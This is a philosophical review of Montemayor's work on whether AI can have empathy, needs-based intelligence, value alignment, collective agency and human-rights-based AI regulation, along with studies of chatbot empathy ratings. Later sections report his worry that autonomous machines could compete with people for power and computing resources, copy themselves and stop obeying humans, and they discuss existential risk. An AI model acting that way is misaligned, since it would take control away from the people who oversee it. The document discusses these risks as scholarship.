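Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, object that sceptics judge artificial empathy by today's systems. They mainly criticise an article in which Perry observed that people like an AI's sympathy until they learn that it came from an AI. Tagesson and Stenseke reply that attitudes can change. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that an AI had a caring motive, and these participants found it more empathetic than the other participants did. Future systems might also be dedicated to one person, which would answer the complaint that a chatbot treats everyone alike.

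This reply works better against Perry than against Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, whose case does not rest only on patients' attitudes. Tagesson and Stenseke accept that there may be obstacles in principle. They also point out that a parent's empathy has value whether or not the child believes in it. By the same reasoning, a patient's belief that a chatbot cares does not make it true. Their objection does count against the claim that AI can only apply rules to cases, because that claim generalises from particular kinds of system.

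Another reply is that the standard is too high. Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026) write in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, the protocol for a planned review, that healthcare usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, without sharing the feelings. AI can plausibly do this. Howcroft and colleagues are answering the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, who argued in The Conversation that having someone acknowledge one's suffering is a matter of respect, but their reply also applies to Montemayor.

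The protocol's definition of clinical empathy does not settle the dispute. Its list of components includes showing an emotional response such as concern, and the dispute is about whether AI can have concern or only display it. Halpern has also spent much of her career arguing that medicine should expect more than detached understanding, and she could be right about what patients need even if many clinicians use the protocol's definition.

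### What the ratings measure

The protocol cites an earlier paper with the same first author, Alastair Howcroft. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared responses to real patients' questions or messages. Chatbots scored significantly higher for empathy in 13 of them, while dermatologists did better in the other two. The researchers could pool 13 of the 15 studies, all of ChatGPT, and found a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in its favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). This is about two points on a ten-point scale, or a 73 per cent chance that ChatGPT will seem more empathic than a clinician in a direct comparison.

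In one of these studies, 64 patients rated answers to 100 real questions on a scale of 1 to 5. ChatGPT-4's answers averaged 4.18 and the physicians' answers averaged 2.70, according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a later review.

These differences are large, but they come from a narrow test. Raters judged only text, and none of them was the patient in the exchange. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, often a single question, and the results varied widely. The length of the AI's answers may explain part of their advantage. In a study of plastic surgery, ChatGPT's brief answers did not score significantly higher than the clinicians'. In all but one study, the raters did not know which answers came from AI. People find the same kind of response less empathic when they believe that AI produced it, according to the Association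 for Psychological Science's *Teaching*.

The ratings do not test the claim that machines cannot have empathy. Montemayor and colleagues had already granted that AI might be good at cognitive empathy, and a stranger's rating of a message cannot show whether its author cares. The ratings do affect the argument's practical importance, because if busy clinicians send curt replies, refusing AI's help has a drawback for patients. Researchers could test the claim about medical benefits more directly in a trial, by telling patients that they were talking to AI and then measuring what they disclosed, whether they followed their treatment and how well they coped.

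### Who answers to the patient?

By 2026 some of the debate had moved from what machines feel to who is responsible for them. In *Why care resists coding*, Wagner (2026) discusses the 2021 paper sympathetically but puts most weight on the need for someone to be answerable for interpreting a patient's needs and for putting things right after a mistake. Wagner accepts that patients may find AI supportive. His example is a patient recently home from hospital who receives automated messages asking about pain and fever. The system may catch warning signs, but it cannot take responsibility for missing what the patient left unsaid.

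Wagner therefore distinguishes between AI that assists a clinician, AI that structures or filters the conversation between clinician and patient, and AI that replaces part of the clinician's work with patients. He thinks the first can be acceptable if the clinician remains answerable, and directs most of his criticism at the third. His position is easier to defend than the argument of principle because it does not require settling whether a machine could feel or care. It also rules out less. A hospital could let a chatbot talk to patients and make a named nurse responsible for reading the conversations and stepping in. That would work only if the nurse had enough time, which is harder to guarantee under the financial pressure that worried Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather.

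## AI, human needs and human rights: the 2023 book and later work

In *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*, Montemayor argues that decisions about who controls AI and who answers for it should follow the international framework of human rights. He starts from the view that people and animals are intelligent because they use their own abilities to satisfy their own needs, and that human rights protect the most basic human needs.

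### Needs of its own

Many AI researchers define intelligence as success in achieving goals. After comparing a wide range of definitions, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. Montemayor replies that tree ferns have thrived in varied environments for much longer than humans have. Ferns meet their biological needs, but they don't seem to have cognitive ones, such as finding out what is around them or working out which problem to tackle next. He therefore adds that an intelligent agent must succeed through its own abilities and for the sake of something it needs.

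Only IEI meets this condition, while EEI merely matches human performance. The terms come from logic, where "the morning star" and "the evening star" have the same extension, the planet Venus, but pick it out in different ways. Similarly, EEI and IEI systems could give the same answers, but someone else would have to set the EEI system's problems and interpret its results.

Montemayor's main example of EEI is GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. When two people talk, each needs to find things out and relies on the other, so they attend to the same things and hold each other to what they say. GPT-3 drew on text that people had written to meet such needs, but had no such needs itself. Montemayor warns that talking to it could become "farcical", because it cannot share a purpose with anyone. He says in the AITEC Podcast interview that to be capable of attention, ChatGPT would need a body and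 an environment in which it could attend to things with people.

He also borrows some examples of failure from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis. When they asked Google when the first bridge was built, it returned an iron bridge from 1779. WolframAlpha gave the distance from San Diego to the Mexican border as 1,144 miles because it measured to the centre of the country. These mistakes date from 2019 and are weak evidence about current systems, but Montemayor's argument doesn't depend on them, because he holds that a system without needs would still be EEI even if its answers were perfect.

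OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is a much harder test. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The agents presumably had to choose which intermediate results to pursue and abandon failing approaches, which is close to what Montemayor means by attention. But mathematicians had posed the problem decades earlier, and we have no reason to think the agents needed the answer, though he could still call this EEI.

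However, if even this doesn't count as evidence of IEI, then no performance on an assigned problem will, and Montemayor needs another way to tell whether a machine has needs. He strongly emphasizes finding problems worth solving, so a machine that chose its own problems and returned to them unprompted would be a better candidate. Even if engineers had built it to do so, that alone would not disqualify it, because evolution gave people their needs and we still regard them as our own.

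### Intelligence without moral standing

Montemayor still holds, as he did in his work with Haladjian, that moral standing requires feeling, so even an IEI machine could lack that standing. He thinks people have dignity partly because their lives contain suffering, pleasure and other experiences that matter to them, not because they are clever, and that such experiences depend on a living body. Bodies have biological needs, which give people and animals reasons to seek some things and avoid others.

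He finds some support for this in the work of Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI. Boden lists nine features usually associated with life, including self-organisation, reproduction and metabolism. An information-processing system could in principle have eight of them, but a computer can only model the ninth, metabolism. If minds require life, and life requires metabolism, then no computer can have a mind. Montemayor accepts this conclusion for feeling but not for intelligence.

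Testing whether feeling requires metabolism is difficult because every creature we are confident has feelings also metabolises, so we cannot learn from these creatures which features matter. Functionalists, who think that mental states depend on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, would expect a machine with the right organisation to feel.

In the podcast, Montemayor says that nobody could know how an AI might suffer, and that trying to protect it from suffering is a waste of time. But if nobody can know, the possibility that an AI suffers can't be ruled out. His own book contains a warning about this. He quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal, who remembers fierce resistance to the idea that animals have empathy, which many people now find obvious.

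In the 3:16 AM interview *Hard Problems and Then Some*, Montemayor says he is "deeply skeptical" that AIs will ever be moral agents, but that their epistemic value might be another reason to protect them. People protect archives and telescopes for a similar reason, without supposing that these objects can be wronged.

### Needs instead of preferences

Value alignment usually means making an AI system's behaviour fit human values. Montemayor thinks there are several alignment problems because people's moral values, beliefs and political commitments can conflict. For example, in Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes it is wrong, so an AI system aligned with Finn's stated beliefs would have handed Jim over.

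The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines that try to achieve people's objectives, not their own. The machines would begin uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's behaviour. Montemayor objects that a machine under such complete control would be a tool. He argues that a genuinely intelligent machine would have its own goals and would not be subservient.

Russell could accept this, because he wants machines that are capable and safe, and it matters little to him whether they meet Montemayor's definition of intelligence. Montemayor has more success with what he calls the Authority Problem, the question of who decides which preferences count. Engineers and investors might decide for everyone. If each person had an AI that served only its owner, the machines could make people's conflicts worse, and even widely shared preferences might be cruel.

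He proposes to base alignment on needs, which vary less from person to person. He draws on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who assess people's freedom by what they are actually able to do and become. Montemayor classifies needs into four kinds:

- Representational needs, such as knowing where things are.
- Biological needs, such as staying healthy.
- Emotional needs, which include caring about others.
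- Rational needs, especially the need to give consistent reasons for one's actions.

In Montemayor's account, attention turns shared needs into shared values. Suppose two friends on a walk notice a squirrel. They can talk about the same animal because both can pick it out and ignore the rest of the park. They also have a reason to look at it together, because they want to keep up the conversation and, in the longer run, the friendship. He thinks people come to agree about what is worth doing in much the same way. A machine with similar needs would attend to similar things, and so would be more likely to share our values.

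But similar needs can also lead to conflict, as when two thirsty people find a small well. A machine that needed electricity and computing power might compete with people for them, however well it understood their situation. This is a serious problem for Montemayor because aligning a machine as he proposes means giving it needs and autonomy, and he says that an autonomous machine would be out of human control. He hopes that attention would reduce the danger, but admits that there can be no guarantee.

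Montemayor's criticism of preferences is also too hasty in places. In an example from Russell, someone wants to be at the top of Mount Everest and their AI takes them there by helicopter. Montemayor says the machine has missed the person's need to do it themselves. Russell can say this too, since he counts everything a person cares about as a preference, including how they get to the top.

Needs are more useful when people's preferences conflict, or when a policy gives them more choices but leaves them worse off. Montemayor writes that when Mexico joined the North American Free Trade Agreement, the government gave members of Indigenous communities individual property rights. This undermined the collective ownership that the communities relied on to meet their needs, even though it looked like an increase in freedom. Someone who considered only what each person could now buy or sell might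 have missed the loss.

Somebody still has to rank the needs. Montemayor's example is a rule that limits which fuels people can use, restricting drivers today to protect health and the environment later. People may agree that freedom and health are both basic needs and still disagree about the rule. He says the ranking should have an objective or consensus-based measure, but this brings back the Authority Problem, since someone has to choose the measure or decide when there is a consensus.

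He admits in the podcast that talk of needs may strike AI researchers as "loosey-goosey". Economists can quantify preferences and use them in decision theory and game theory, but nobody has worked out how to do the same with needs. He mentions a paper by Antonio Damasio and two colleagues as a start, because they also want to base AI on needs. Until someone quantifies needs, engineers cannot train a system to meet Montemayor's standard or measure how far it falls short.

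### NASA and collective agents

Montemayor also suggests that AI may be more like an institution than an individual. His example is NASA, which has sent people to the Moon using knowledge that its staff hold collectively. It has goals, and it attends to some problems and not others. Nobody thinks that NASA itself enjoys a successful launch, but people can sue it. Montemayor concludes that a group can be an epistemic agent without being a moral one, and that epistemic agency is enough for legal standing.

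He developed some of this material with the philosopher Garrett Mindt, with whom he had written the 2020 roadmap for artificial general intelligence. The book includes their diagrams of Alvin Goldman's three spheres of social epistemology (the study of how groups acquire knowledge) and of how these spheres might expand beyond humans. The collective view also appeals to Montemayor politically because it presents AI as a powerful institution that the public has to regulate, rather than as a personal AI that follows its owner around like a pet.

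In the podcast he says he is "not super committed" to this view. That seems wise, because NASA consists of people who have needs and can answer for their mistakes. The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes are collective in a different sense. If Montemayor says NASA has its own goals even though politicians set many of them, he has to explain why a large group of AI agents does not have its own goals. If he says NASA's goals are its own because its members are people, AI agents on their own are not much like NASA.

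He could say that the collective includes the people who build and use the agents. The dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes proof fits this view, because it is between people and a company, and nobody expects the agents to settle it. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

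The connection between epistemic agency and legal standing is weaker than Montemayor suggests. A shell company with no employees can own property and sue, although it knows nothing. A group of friends who do research together may know a great deal and still be unable to sue as a group. Governments grant legal standing largely because it is useful, and the consequences of giving it to AI matter more than whether the system knows things. Legal standing for AI could help victims if it gave them someone to sue, but it could also hurt them if a company shifted its liability onto a system that owned nothing.

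### A framework built on two covenants

Montemayor's policy proposal does not depend on whether AI is a collective agent. Since intelligence produces and distributes knowledge, he thinks it should benefit everyone, as science should. He compares AI to nuclear proliferation, which no single country can control. He sees dangers both in companies developing AI for their customers, as in the United States, and in governments developing it for national or military advantage, as in China.

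Montemayor wants an international framework based on the two human rights covenants that the United Nations adopted after the Second World War. One protects civil and political rights, including privacy and freedom of expression. The other protects economic, social and cultural rights, including a right to share in the benefits of scientific progress. Using both is consistent with his law thesis, in which he rejected the idea that the first group of rights should always prevail over the second.

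Such a framework would have to prevent companies from exploiting people's data and stop a few industrialised countries from controlling the production of knowledge. Montemayor doesn't think open-source AI is enough, because people can have access to a system that still works against their interests. If machines become generally intelligent, he wants them to be our "epistemic peers, not our epistemic oppressors".

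The covenants are a difficult foundation, though. The United States has never ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights, and China has never ratified the one on civil and political rights, so each of the two leading AI powers is bound by only half of the framework. The covenants also impose obligations on states, so the international approach would depend on states passing and enforcing their own laws to control companies.

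Montemayor concedes that a framework based on human rights "sounds like a lot of, you know, empty words to most people". He says that it needs a means of enforcement and does not have one yet. He replies that the alternatives, leaving AI to companies or to national governments, are also bad. That is a reason to start negotiating, but he doesn't say what the first enforceable rule should be.

He describes the American alternative as "total deregulation", which is no longer accurate. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). California has required published frameworks and incident reports since January 2026, and a similar law in Illinois takes effect at the start of 2027.

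These laws deal with only part of Montemayor's complaint. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company above the threshold. Montemayor had already complained that Google could break European rules and simply pay the fine. His complaint also covered privacy, copyright and secrecy over training data, which safety frameworks do little to address.

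### Is existential risk a distraction?

Many people who work on AI safety worry most about existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently end its control over its own future. Montemayor calls this approach important and "not entirely unjustified", but a distraction. He finds the scenarios speculative and compares them to Hollywood films. He also associates the approach with "long-termism", a concern for generations in the distant future, while AI is already damaging the environment, reinforcing racial bias and harming workers and public debate. He thinks the approach gives governments little to do except stop the technology, whereas they can reduce present harms by regulating companies.

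Much of the case against this view comes from his own book. He writes that genuinely intelligent machines would be autonomous and "unpredictably dangerous". He says that even machines no smarter than gorillas could be a nightmare if they copied themselves and stopped obeying people. If there is a real chance of building such machines within a few decades, the danger is to people alive today and their children, so nobody has to care about the distant future to want to prevent it. The scenarios are speculative, but evidence that AI had caused human extinction would come too late for governments to act on.

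Machines could also be dangerous without having needs, because a tool that very competently pursues a badly chosen goal could do enormous damage. Montemayor writes that AI is "either big trouble or no problem at all", because a machine without autonomy is only a tool. But he recognises elsewhere in the book that EEI could create considerable risks, so the fact that today's systems lack needs should not reassure him much.

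Later laws have also weakened his point about policy. Legislators wrote the California and New York laws largely to prevent catastrophes, and these laws regulate developers without stopping AI. A human rights framework would have to cover catastrophes in any case, since the covenant on civil and political rights protects the right to life.

Montemayor may still be right that politicians have limited time, and that a company can use warnings about future machines to avoid questions about what it is doing now. That would be a reason to watch how companies use the warnings. To show that research on existential risk is itself a distraction, he would need evidence that it takes money or political effort away from present harms, and he offers none.

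### AI as a tool for collective attention

Montemayor returned to the regulation of AI with Carolyn Dicey Jennings, a philosopher at the University of California, Merced, who has written two books on attention and mental control. People often have competing interests, such as wanting to finish a chapter and wanting to check their phone. On Jennings's account, attention is how all of a person's interests together determine which of the two gets priority.

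In the abstract of a talk on collective attention, Jennings extends this account to groups. The interests that members share could jointly determine which of its competing interests the group acts on. This depends on how the members are related to one another, so the group does not need experiences or intentions of its own. Montemayor made a similar assumption about NASA.

In *Attention and collective interests in artificial intelligence* (2025), Jennings and Montemayor treat AI as a tool for collective attention rather than a standalone agent. This fits Montemayor's earlier view that existing systems are sophisticated automation at best. It is harder to reconcile with his earlier suggestion that AI might itself be a collective agent. If AI is like a telescope that helps NASA attend to a distant galaxy, the agent is the group of people who use or control it. Montemayor was never very committed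 to that suggestion, so giving it up makes little difference to his position.

The difference matters for regulation. If AI were an agent, a court might one day hold it responsible for its actions, whereas if it is a tool, people remain responsible. Regulators then need to find out whose interests it serves, which may not be obvious to its users. In *The death and rebirth of attention*, Jennings warns that social media harnesses people's attention for incentives that are not their own, and that people are trading individual power for collective power.

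Serving a group's shared interests would not be enough to make AI fair, because most members of a group may be happy to ignore or exploit the rest. A tool that served the group's collective attention perfectly would help the majority do this. Human rights would be useful because they limit what a group may do to its members, whatever the majority wants.
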